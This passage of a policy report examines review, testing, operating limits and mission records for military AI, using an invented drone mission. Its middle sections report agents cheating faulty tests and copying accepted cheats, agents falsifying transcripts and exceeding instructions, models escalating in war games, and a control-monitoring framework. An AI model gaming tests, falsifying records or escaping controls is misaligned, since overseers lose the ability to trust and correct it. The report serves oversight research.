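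The repository may be the most useful of these ideas, because a near miss in one brigade could prompt a new review before another brigade kills someone. A House subcommittee's draft, published by the House Armed Services Committee, included a similar programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

A lack of funding could undo the testing provision. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the test office's funding by two-thirds. According to CSIS, the same year's request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, whose products the office would have to check, was about $54 billion, up from an initial budget of $225 million.

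None of this was law by 8 December 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text combining its own bill, reported on 16 June, with the one the House passed on 22 July. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. Negotiators often change or drop a committee's proposals, so the Senate committee's June provisions may differ from what the Pentagon must follow if the bill is enacted.

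### Britain and Sweden

Britain's JSP 936, a set of rules on "dependable" AI that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers AI throughout the armed forces, from office software to drones, rather than weapons alone. Each major part of the organisation must have a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life and refer more serious risks to more senior people. Military lawyers separately carry out the Article 36 review of weapons.

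Sweden has reviewed weapons since 1974 and uses a standing delegation of lawyers, doctors and weapons specialists. The armed forces and the procurement agency must report projects to the delegation early, and it can press for design changes or limits on use. The table compares how far these procedures would apply to the invented mission.

| System | American senior review | JSP 936 | Swedish weapons review |
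|---|---|---|---|
| Planning tool | No, unless it is part of a weapon system | Yes | Probably not |
| Cyber agent | No | Yes | Probably, as a means of warfare |
| Drones | Yes, twice | Yes | Yes |

Under the rules in the American column, the cyber agent could still be reviewed. US Air Force rules, for instance, require a legal review of cyber capabilities as well as weapons, but no under secretary would have to approve the agent.

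JSP 936 covers the widest range of systems, but its weakness is that the ministry largely judges its own projects. A team that must complete a risk assessment even for a payroll program may come to treat the assessment for a targeting program as paperwork too. The Swedish delegation examines fewer systems but brings in people from outside the project, who are more likely to ask what else on a road could be mistaken for a rocket launcher.

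### Whether decision-support tools should need review

Software that leaves the formal decision to a person can usually enter service without a weapons review. The argument for exempting such software is that a recommendation harms nobody until an officer accepts it, and the law already governs both the officer and the weapon. Armies have never sent maps or spreadsheets for legal review, though errors in both have killed civilians.

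That argument depends on the officer making a real check, and the reported failures at Minab show how weak that check can be. Article 36 also covers new methods of warfare, not only weapons. Maven, which CSIS says became a formal Pentagon programme of record in March 2026, lets far fewer people produce the same number of targets. An army that adopts such a tool is arguably adopting a new method of warfare.

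Opponents reply that almost any military software influences an attack somehow, so reviewers would have too much work. They are right about a rule that covers all such software. Suppose an army has 400 of these programs, each updated monthly, and a lawyer needs five days to review each update. That makes 4,800 reviews and 24,000 working days a year, which would take 120 lawyers working 200 days each and leave them little time to think about any of the reviews.

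A narrower rule could cover only tools that propose or rank targets, choose where weapons may search, or estimate civilian harm. If there are 20 of these and each needs a new review twice a year, six lawyers could spend 30 days on each review. The rule would cover the brigade's planning tool but not a program that reroutes ammunition lorries.

A reviewer would have to ask different questions about targeting software than about a missile. These include whether the officer can see how old the evidence is and where it came from, whether the software shows how uncertain its results are or gives only coordinates, and what happens when staff dismiss a warning, as they reportedly did at Minab. A review could have required the software to withhold any target whose record was out of date until someone had checked it.

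According to Basumallik and colleagues, American law requires a Pentagon team to produce a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and apply it to the department's major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Maven would meet that threshold, but a planning tool used by one brigade's staff might not, even if its proposals put many people at risk.

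## Testing and assurance cases

The lawyers and officials who approve a weapon rarely see it work. They rely on what testers tell them, and so does the commander who later sends the weapon out.

Militaries call the testers' checks TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Testing means running the system under chosen conditions and recording what it does. Evaluation means judging what the results mean for the system's intended job. Verification checks the system against its specification, while validation checks whether the specification fits the real task. Suppose the specification required the drones to recognise 95 of 100 launchers in a set of photographs. Drones that did this would pass verification, but they could still fail validation if the photographs showed only launchers, tanks and empty road, because the valley also has lorries.

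### What each method can establish

An agent that chooses among ten options at each of 20 steps can produce 10^20 plans, and a computer that simulated a million of them every second would need about three million years to try them all. Weather, terrain, bystanders and enemy action can also combine into billions or trillions of scenarios, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). Testers can therefore only try a sample of cases or prove general properties of the software.

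| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the planner behaves in very many situations, including ones too dangerous to stage | Whether the simulated world contains the things that matter in the real one |
| Hardware trials | Whether sensors, motors and software work together in real dust, cold and jamming | Rare failures, because flights are few |
| Live exercises | How crews use the system and whether they notice when it goes wrong | How the same crews behave when someone is shooting at them |
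| Red-teaming, in which a hostile team tries to make the system fail | That a particular weakness exists | Whether there are others |
| Formal verification, which is mathematical proof about the software | That the software cannot break a precisely stated rule, in any state that the proof covers | Whether the rule and the mathematical model match reality |

Formal verification gives the firmest results, but it can establish the fewest properties. Engineers might prove that the drones' software never attacks when the drone's calculated position is outside the search area. That proof would cover every plan the drone could make, which no number of test flights could do. But if jamming shifted the calculated position by two kilometres, the drone could attack outside the area without breaking the rule. Engineers also cannot prove that the software tells launchers from pipes, because nobody has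 a mathematical definition of what a launcher looks like.

Testing recognition software requires pictures. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) calls for an independent set of test data that developers never see, with examples unlike those in the training data, so that developers can't tune the software to the test. However, the set will include an object such as a pipe only if whoever assembles it thinks to add one.

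Testers also have to score how an agent reached its goal. The brigade's cyber agent blinded the radar but also caused the hospital's outage, and a test that recorded only the effect on the radar would have counted that as a success. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, makes the related point that technical measures of a system may not correspond to how well it performs in operations.

No test method is enough by itself, so the guidebook recommends combining them, starting with small simulated experiments and adding real equipment as the system matures. In a mixed exercise, two real drones could fly alongside ten simulated ones and search for a simulated convoy. This is cheaper than staging everything, and it lets testers repeat a communications link failure as often as they like.

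### How many trials are enough

Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to complete a mission, gets each one right with probability 0.99, and makes its errors independently. It would complete about 82 per cent of missions without error (0.99^20). To raise that to 99 per cent, it would have to get each step right with a probability of about 0.9995, or make about one error in 2,000 steps.

Demonstrating such low rates takes a lot of trials. A system that fails with probability *p* passes *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95 per cent confidence, testers choose *n* so that a system with an unacceptable failure rate would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If they want to show that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000, then:

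0.999^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a drone fails on fewer than one flight in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 flights without a failure. The usual shortcut is to divide three by the failure rate. If one flight fails, they need about 4,700. At ten flights a day, 3,000 flights take 300 days. Smaller tests can easily miss a dangerous fault. If drones mistake one civilian lorry in 500 for a launcher, they have a 55 per cent chance of making no mistakes in a test with 300 civilian lorries.

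Both calculations assume independence, and each goes wrong in a different way without it. If one bad map causes all the errors, they will cluster in the same missions. At one extreme, only 1 per cent of missions contain an error, but the agent gets all 20 steps wrong in those missions. At the other extreme, errors never occur together, and 20 per cent of missions contain one. The figure of 18 per cent is therefore near the top of the possible range, and it does not show how many errors an affected mission will contain.

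Correlation between flights is a more serious problem for the count of trials. Suppose the 3,000 flights consist of 30 scenarios flown 100 times each, and the software nearly always does the same thing in the same scenario. The testers have then run about 30 independent trials. At 95 per cent confidence, these show only that the software fails in fewer than about one scenario in ten.

The figures are even less useful against an enemy, because trials measure how often a system fails in situations the testers chose, while an enemy will look for situations in which it fails. If one vehicle in 1,000 has markings that confuse the drones, the enemy can paint those markings on every launcher. It might also send lorries loaded with pipes through the valley to draw the drones' fire, at great risk to the drivers. Red-teaming is a better guide, though a red team may be less inventive than people whose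 lives depend on fooling the drones.

Updates also make test results out of date. Three thousand successful flights are evidence about the version that flew them, and if a new version arrives every fortnight, that version will be replaced long before a 300-day test ends. Testers can keep some of the old evidence by running both versions on the same recorded images and examining every case in which they disagree. This works well for recognition but badly for planning, because one different choice early in a mission changes what the agent encounters afterwards.

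### An assurance case for the drones

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It divides a top claim into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each, along with the assumptions on which the evidence depends. The brigade's top claim might have been: "During one search of this valley with the current software, the chance that a drone attacks a civilian lorry is no more than 2 per cent."

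| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The software mistakes at most one civilian lorry in 500 for a launcher | A test on about 1,500 lorries, none of which the developers had seen, without a mistake | Lorries in the valley look like the lorries in the test |
| The drones will inspect no more than ten civilian lorries | Traffic counts at the same hours during the previous week | Traffic stays the same |
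| The drones will not attack outside the search area | Proof that the software respects the boundary, and flight trials under jamming | The drones know their position closely enough |

The first two claims support the figure in the top claim, since ten lorries with a one in 500 chance each give 2 per cent. The third limits the count to traffic inside the area. A full case would also need to cover the limits that apply when the link fails.

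The assumption most likely to fail is that local lorries look like the ones in the test. Traffic is easy to count again on the morning of the mission, but nobody can list every load that might resemble a launch tube. Suppose one lorry in 20 carries pipes and the software mistakes half of those for launchers. It then misidentifies one lorry in 40, and the chance of at least one mistaken attack among ten lorries is 1 − (39/40)^10, or about 22 per cent. The top claim would be wrong by a factor of 11, even though the test was conducted honestly and the arithmetic was correct.

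Writing the assumption down might have led an officer to ask what the lorries in the valley carry, and an inquiry could have learned from it who had accepted the assumption and why. An assurance case for the cyber agent would have been harder to write. To support the claim that the agent would disable only the radar, the brigade would have needed evidence about an enemy network that nobody had yet seen, so an honest author would have had to leave the evidence for that claim blank.

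### The record in nuclear power and aviation

Safety engineers have decades of experience with such arguments, which they usually call safety cases. Britain requires one for every nuclear site. In 2018, inspections of a reactor at Hunterston in Scotland found about 370 cracks in its graphite core, but the safety case allowed only 350. The reactor stayed shut until the regulator had accepted a revised case, and it restarted in August 2020. The limit had been set before anyone was under pressure to keep the reactor running, so the operator could not simply decide that 370 cracks were acceptable.

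A safety case helped European air traffic managers halve the vertical distance between high-flying aircraft in January 2002. They measured how accurately aircraft kept their height, used the results to model the risk of collision, and continued measuring after the change. Argument has to supplement trials because trials alone can't show that a passenger jet is safe enough. Regulators want catastrophic failures of a system to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and by the rule of three, showing this by flying would take about three billion hours without such a failure.

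The method's worst failure was also in aviation. On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that it left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and more than 30 per cent unclassified. A careful safety case would probably have caught the danger. Almost everyone involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was already safe, so they treated the case as paperwork.

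The American engineer Nancy Leveson thinks this is a weakness of the method itself. People who argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and she would rather they try to show that it is unsafe. Defenders can answer that a good case includes the objections and that an independent reviewer should attack it, though how well this works depends on the reviewer. It is also hard to say how many accidents safety cases have prevented, because countries that require them differ from others in many other ways.

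The Pentagon's guidebook recommends assurance cases for most of the problems it lists. People may be more tempted to treat an assurance case as paperwork for a weapon than for a reactor, because its writers want the weapon deployed, critics may lack clearance to read the case, and the people at risk live in another country.

### Rule-breaking that spreads between agents

Most assurance cases build up from tests of separate parts. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 30 experts who doubted that this works for agents. They warned that agents behave differently when chained together than when tested alone, and that one agent's failure can cause others to fail. This was expert opinion, but an experiment published in November supports it.

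*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents had instructions not to use tricks to get past the test, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent cheated if it got past the faulty test anyway, typically by writing code to return the wrong answer that the test expected.

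Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid also put agents in teams that shared a record of one another's work. An automatic check marked code in the record as accepted if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent cheated. Most of the increase came from a sentence telling agents that code that passed would be accepted. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

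Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards. Among agents that received a warning, 20 per cent cheated when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82 per cent when it was labelled as accepted.

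Vaid also placed one cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Within three rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

The main lesson for military testers is that an error rate measured on one agent may be useless for predicting how a team will behave. Suppose a headquarters uses 16 agents to prepare target files, and each breaks a rule 7 per cent of the time when working alone. If they acted independently, about one of the 16 would break it. If they saw a cheat accepted and responded as Vaid's agents did, about 15 would. For instance, an agent might invent a date for a satellite picture because an automatic check rejects files without one, and the others might then do the same. Testers should therefore plant a bad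 file in the shared record and see how the team responds. They could also check whether deleting rejected work stops the cheating from spreading, which Vaid did not test.

The experiments do not show that armed drones would learn from one another to attack civilians. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and nobody could have been hurt. The cheating also did not always carry over to new problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but the effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

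The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than a rival from OpenAI did. For an army deciding whether to buy a model, a good result for one version in one setting is therefore weak evidence about other versions or settings.

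### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have tested how language models behave as national leaders or their advisers. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes simulations in which eight copies of a model each ran an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. Their options ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested tended to escalate, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

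Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a similar experiment with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 two-sided crisis games against one another and against themselves. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or gave way completely. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

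Those results are alarming, but without human players for comparison, they don't show whether the models were more warlike than people would have been. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) made that comparison in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, using teams drawn from 214 national security experts and teams simulated by a language model. The human and simulated teams broadly agreed on strategy but differed on particular actions. The simulated teams could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them considerably.

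The studies have more bearing on planning tools like the brigade's, which choose the options an officer sees, than on nuclear command. Nobody proposes to let a chatbot command a nuclear force, and a model role-playing a president may treat the scenario as fiction. But if a deadline can make a cautious model aggressive, a planning tool that passed its tests without time pressure might propose harsher plans in battle. Testers can check for this by giving the tool the same situation many times with different deadlines and wording, and comparing its proposals with those of experienced staff. The published results cannot replace this test, because they come from other models playing other games.

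### What the Pentagon's guidance covers

The Pentagon has detailed guidance on testing AI, but it largely doesn't cover systems that plan. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing (realistic trials with ordinary troops) took effect in December 2024. It concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples, such as software that recognises vehicles. As issued, it leaves out generative AI and models that learn by trial and error, though its drafters promised to add them once test procedures for them had matured.

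The September 2025 guidebook gives non-binding advice on developmental testing of systems that act physically, so it applies to the brigade's drones but not to the planning tool or the cyber agent. A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers AI more generally.

NSPM-11 should fill some of the gap. The president ordered standard testing methods, which were due at the White House on 3 October 2026. They are to include ways to check that high-security AI systems meet requirements and to maintain those systems afterwards. The White House also asked for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

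The memorandum sensibly distinguishes reliability, which is performing as required "under given conditions", from robustness, which includes performance outside the intended conditions. Three thousand flights on a test range are evidence of reliability but provide very little evidence of robustness. A team that reports a single success rate has therefore not provided what the memorandum calls for.

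### The independent test office

Someone outside the programme has to check the results, because the people who build a system want it to pass. At the Pentagon, this is mainly the job of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983 after scandals over weapons that had failed in combat or in tests. The director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress.

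In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office, saying they would save $300 million a year and remove redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the number of authorised civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, shows that the number had risen to 45 by January 2026. The land warfare team had 19 posts before the cuts and five in January, while the cyber team had recovered to nine of its previous ten.

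The office also oversaw fewer programmes in 2025, 173 compared with 265 in 2024, partly because some had ended or merged. Remaining staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to cover, some in unfamiliar fields, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months because a support contract had stopped.

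The office's acting director gave a more positive account in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (DOT&E, 2026), writing that the office had continued to ensure adequate testing. That may be true of the programmes it still follows closely. But GAO concluded that the cuts limit the breadth and depth of its oversight, and the complaints came from the staff who carry out that oversight.

Fast-track purchases are the biggest gap in oversight. In an August letter (Senator Warren's office, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, cite the auditors' finding that only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes were on the oversight list in February. Some of the office's staff fear that the military services could use the fast track to avoid realistic tests. A cheap drone that an army wants within months is a natural candidate for the fast track. The January strategy of the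 Department of War (2026) also set up Swarm Forge, a competition to "discover, test, and scale" new ways of fighting with AI. Testing within such a programme is useful, but the testers share its goal of getting something into service.

Another small office, which oversees responsible use of AI, has a similar problem. It had filled three of its ten posts by February, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

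Even when the test office finds a fault, outsiders may no longer hear of it. For decades the office published unclassified annual reports on major weapons, but by 31 July 2026 all of them had gone from its website. Warren and Norcross complained about this, and Terrill (2026) reported it in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. Those reports could matter in court because a case against a commander or a supplier may depend on what they knew about a fault. To show that knowledge, a prosecutor or a victim's lawyer would first have to learn that somebody had tested for the fault.

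## Limits set before launch and records kept for investigators

Test results can help a commander set a system's operating envelope, which is the area, time, target types and conditions within which it may act.

A commander's intent usually begins as a sentence, such as "destroy the launchers before they fire, and don't hit the traffic". The staff must turn "the launchers" into a target type and set a boundary and an end time. They must also decide what the drones do if the communications link fails, which the sentence doesn't cover. An officer can sign for each of these choices. If a drone attacks within these limits, an inquiry can start with whoever signed for them, and if it attacks outside them, with whoever built, tested or loaded the software.

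The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) proposes treaty limits on how long a weapon may operate, over what area, and how many engagements it may carry out, in addition to restrictions on targets and on use near civilians. The ICRC argues that because the user doesn't know the specific target, the commander must assess beforehand every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active. Doubling both the area and the duration would roughly quadruple what the commander has to assess.

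American policy already requires limits on time and area. Scharre (2023) points out that the earlier version of Directive 3000.09 limited only time. The 2023 revision added area but softened the standard for testing. Tests must now "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will stay within its limits, whereas the earlier version required them to "ensure" it.

A limit is more reliable if the agent cannot override it. Instructions alone did not stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but a timer that disconnects a drone's detonator works regardless of the planning software's output.

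### An envelope for the brigade's drones

The brigade in the invented mission could have given its twelve drones the following envelope.

| Limit | Order | What enforces it | Would it have prevented the lorry strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Attack only inside the search area, and never within 200 metres of the main road | A check of the drone's position | Only if the lorry was on or near the main road |
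| Time | No attacks after minute 60 | A clock on each drone | Yes, because the strike came at minute 95 |
| Target types | Attack only rocket launchers | The recognition software | No, because the software took the pipes for launch tubes |
| Number of strikes | Four drones may strike once each, and the other eight may only search | A setting on each drone | Only if one of the other eight had found the lorry |
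| Lost link | After two minutes without a link, stop attacking, keep filming and fly home | A timer on each drone | Yes |

The two limits that would certainly have saved the driver depend on a clock, which jamming cannot stop. The limit on target types depends on the same software that made the mistake. The total number of strikes allowed is divided among the drones beforehand because they cannot keep a shared count without communicating.

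The envelope would not have prevented every mistake. With the link working, a drone could still have attacked a lorry at minute 20 while a busy operator failed to intervene. If the busy valley's 300 civilian lorries pass at an even rate during a 100-minute search, drones that stop attacking at minute 42 inspect 126 of them. With one error in every 500 inspections, stopping then cuts the chance of at least one mistaken attack from about 45 per cent to 22 per cent. The hospital would still have lost its network. Preventing that requires separate limits on which systems the cyber agent may disable.

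A drawback of the lost-link rule is that the enemy could protect its launchers with a jammer, but drones that keep filming can bring back locations for a second attack. Davit Khachatryan likewise recommends that systems default to conservative modes, such as surveillance only, when conditions are uncertain. A commander who thought the launchers worth the risk could still order the drones to keep attacking over ground known to be empty, and the record would show who made that choice.

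A 1907 treaty on naval mines, which the ICRC cites as a precedent, required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the user lost control of them. A one-hour limit would not have prevented the brigade's strike, because its drone hit the lorry 55 minutes after the link failed.

### Measuring control during a mission

A drone can stay within the limits set before launch while its operator gradually loses control of it. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, March 2026) proposes measuring that control throughout a mission. It identifies six ways people can lose control of a military agent and gives a measure for each. In the table, 1 means full control and 0 means none.

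| Failure | What goes wrong | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an order differently from the operator | Average agreement between intended and actual meaning |
| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but hardly changes its behaviour | Actual change divided by intended change, scaled against a target |
| Belief resistance | The agent trusts its own evidence over the operator's judgement | 1 minus the largest gap between their levels of confidence in a key assessment, scaled against a maximum |
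| Commitment irreversibility | Small, authorised actions add up to something nobody can undo | Share of the budget for irreversible actions that remains |
| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent goes out of date | Falls from 1 towards 0 as time passes since the last confirmed update |
| Cascade severance | Agents react to one another's odd behaviour until people lose control of the group | Share of agents that answer test orders correctly and behave as ordered |

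The control quality score is the lowest of the six measures. Sahoo chose the lowest rather than an average so that a high score on one measure cannot mask a low score on another.

Each action gets a score for how hard it is to undo, from 0 for reading a database to 1 for authorising the release of a weapon. The agent adds up these scores and must ask for new authority when the total reaches the budget set by the commander. A group of agents also has a collective budget. Scoring can be difficult. Disabling a network might receive a low score because engineers can restart it, even though a patient could die during the outage.

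As the control quality score falls, the agent loses freedom.

| Score | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | The mission continues with routine monitoring |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated | Operators hold more frequent checkpoints and send more test orders |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted | The agent may take only reversible actions, and its budget is frozen |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal | The agent protects itself and holds its position, and needs permission for each action |
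| Below 0.2 | Safe state | The agent returns to base, holds its position or shuts down |

Software outside the agent enforces these restrictions, so the agent cannot reason its way around them. An agent that misses a scheduled checkpoint is also limited to reversible actions until contact resumes. With checkpoints every 15 minutes, the brigade's drones would have missed the one at minute 45 and could not have attacked the lorry.

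### Sahoo's eight-drone scenario

Sahoo illustrates the framework with eight drones watching a contested river crossing. Each drone has a budget of 5 and the group has a budget of 25, with checkpoints every 15 minutes. The table lists the six measures in the same order as before.

| Minute | Event | Six measures | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mission starts | 0.95, 0.92, 0.95, 0.98, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.92 | Normal |
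| 23 | False sensor data convinces three drones that a valuable target is near | 0.93, 0.90, 0.64, 0.88, 0.85, 1.0 | 0.64 | Elevated |
| 28 | The commander tells the drones to disregard the target, but one makes only 40 per cent of the intended change | 0.91, 0.67, 0.58, 0.71, 0.80, 1.0 | 0.58 | Restricted |
| 33 | The commander resets that drone's contested beliefs, and it rebuilds them from approved sources | 0.92, 0.88, 0.82, 0.71, 0.90, 1.0 | 0.71 | Elevated |
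| 45 | The drones complete a scheduled checkpoint | Not given individually | 0.86 | Normal |

The scenario is invented, and nobody has tested the framework on real drones. Sahoo does not explain why the levels change at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and acknowledges that the measures need calibration.

The correction measure also appears inconsistent. Its formula divides the ratio of actual to intended change by a target and caps the result at 1. At minute 28, a ratio of 0.4 becomes 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. But the ratios of 0.92 at the start and 0.88 at minute 33 go into the score unchanged, which implies a target of 1. The target might vary with the size of the correction, but Sahoo doesn't say so.

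Without scaling, the correction measure at minute 28 would be 0.40. This would lower the overall score from 0.58 to 0.40, the border between restricted and minimal autonomy. With scaling, the measure was 0.67, so the drone's failure to obey did not affect the overall score, which the gap in beliefs had already lowered to 0.58. A measure of 0.67 also would not have triggered the alert for ignored corrections, which is set at 0.6.

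Another problem is that spending the budget lowers the score even when the operator has perfect control. Once a drone has used more than 2 of its 5 points, the budget measure drops below 0.6 and the rules freeze the rest, so a commander who grants 5 points has in effect granted little more than 2. The recovery to 0.86 at minute 45 is also a problem. The budget measure stood at 0.71 and spent points do not return, so the recovery is impossible unless somebody topped up the budget, and the scenario mentions no top-up.

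Sahoo could correct the arithmetic without changing the design. A more basic limitation is that the score measures whether the agent follows the operator, not whether either is right. If the brigade's operator had also mistaken the pipes for launch tubes, all six measures could have been close to 1 when the drone struck. Operators would also have to state their confidence in each key assessment while supervising a fleet, and Sahoo lists their workload among the unsolved problems. An enemy could also feed the drones false data to lower the score and halt the mission, which Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance".

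The framework is still useful for accountability because it assigns each safeguard to developers, buyers, commanders or regulators, and creates a timeline of when control weakened and who received a warning. An army could adopt the missed-checkpoint rule and the external enforcement now. Until someone tests the combined score, the army would do better to show commanders the six measures separately.

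### What a mission record must contain

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that relevant personnel be able to audit technologies and data sources, but it does not specify what a unit must record on each mission. According to Jenkins and colleagues, investigators need to be able to establish which people and systems were involved, along with the data, model versions, approvals and circumstances. The table applies this list to the invented mission and adds the person each step should lead to.

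| Step | What the record must show | Person it must name |
|---|---|---|
| The planning tool proposes a search area | Software version, reports used and their dates, areas it ranked lower | The officer who chose its data sources and settings |
| The commander approves the area | What the screen showed, how long the commander looked at it, any doubts the staff raised | The commander |
| Technicians prepare the drones | Version of the recognition software, known error rates, the full envelope | The officer who signed the envelope |
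| The cyber agent disables the regional network | Routes it considered, what it found about other users, every command it ran | The officer who approved that network or let the agent choose |
| The link fails at minute 40 | Last signal from each drone, last order each received, what the operator did next | The operator, and the officer who decided that the drones would continue |
| A drone strikes the lorry at minute 95 | The image, the software's classification and confidence, position, time | The officer who authorised attacks without a link |
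| The brigade assesses the results | When anyone learned of the driver's death, and whether the same software flew again | The officer responsible for following up |

The brigade's orders named a responsible person for the second step but for no other. Launch software could prevent such omissions by blocking the drones' release until every required name is entered. Investigators would then know whom to question, although a name in the record would not prove that the person was at fault.

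All the systems also need synchronised clocks. If the cyber agent's clock is five minutes off, investigators may be unable to tell whether an officer approved the attack on the network before or after it happened.

If a language model did the planning, the unit should keep the model's written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) indicates that such reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reached its decision, so investigators should compare it with the data the model received and the commands it issued. They can also rerun the same version of the model on the same inputs, though it may give a different answer each time.

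### Jammed drones and classified logs

The data is easy to store, since 95 minutes of video at two megabits a second takes up about 1.4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory card. Recovering it is harder, because the card may burn with the drone or fall into enemy hands, and jamming may prevent the drone from transmitting a copy. Before it attacks, a drone could send a compressed image to another drone nearby over a short-range link, if jamming doesn't block it. Encryption would protect the contents if the enemy found the card.

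If every copy is lost, the brigade still has whatever it recorded before launch. Investigators could run the same software on pictures of similar lorries to see whether it misidentifies their loads as launch tubes. They should also account for each missing drone. A drone that flew at 60 kilometres an hour for 55 minutes after its last signal could have travelled 55 kilometres, so if its boundary check failed, it could have endangered people far outside the search area.

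The people who keep a record may have reasons to change it. The BBC reported that in 2016 somebody permanently deleted an unknown quantity of data from a British special forces server before military police investigating killings in Afghanistan arrived to examine it.

Jenkins and colleagues suggest cryptographic integrity checks, which can reveal such changes. When a mission ends, a computer calculates a short digital fingerprint of each log, and the unit sends it to an office outside its chain of command. The fingerprint tells that office nothing about the log's contents. Changing even one character in the log would produce a different fingerprint, so investigators can later check whether the log they receive is the original. The check cannot show that the log was accurate in the first place, and agents can falsify records, as they did with transcripts in OpenAI's test. Numbering the logs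 in sequence would help reveal a missing one.

Logs can expose intelligence sources and weaknesses in a weapon, so armies have good reason to classify parts of them. Sahoo proposes that armies keep technical details secret but tell civilian oversight bodies that an incident happened, who was accountable and what the army changed. Jenkins and colleagues propose setting each person's level of access by their role. In the brigade's case, military investigators would need the full logs, and a court or legislative committee should be able to examine the relevant parts in closed session. The driver's family should at least learn what struck him, who authorised the mission and why the drones kept searching, which the army can explain without publishing the drone's code.

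Some logs may belong to a supplier or an ally. The army should secure access to them in the contract or agreement, because a company that runs a planning tool on its own servers might delete old records before anyone requests them.

### The duty to investigate

International humanitarian law requires states to repress grave breaches, the most serious violations, and to suppress all others. In practice, states must investigate suspected violations, but Just Security's *Investigating Misconduct in War Is Already Difficult* points out that the law does not specify how they must investigate or what evidence they must collect. A state could therefore field a drone that leaves no record and later say truthfully that it had examined all the available evidence.

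Human rights law can add to the duty to investigate. In September 2009 a German colonel ordered an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz in Afghanistan, and it killed dozens of civilians. German prosecutors closed the case because they accepted that the colonel had believed only insurgents were present. They could check this account against recordings of the radio traffic and infrared images from the aircraft. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had been obliged to investigate and had done so adequately. If the aircraft had been drones with no communications link and no surviving stored data, the prosecutors would have had to rely much more on the colonel's word.

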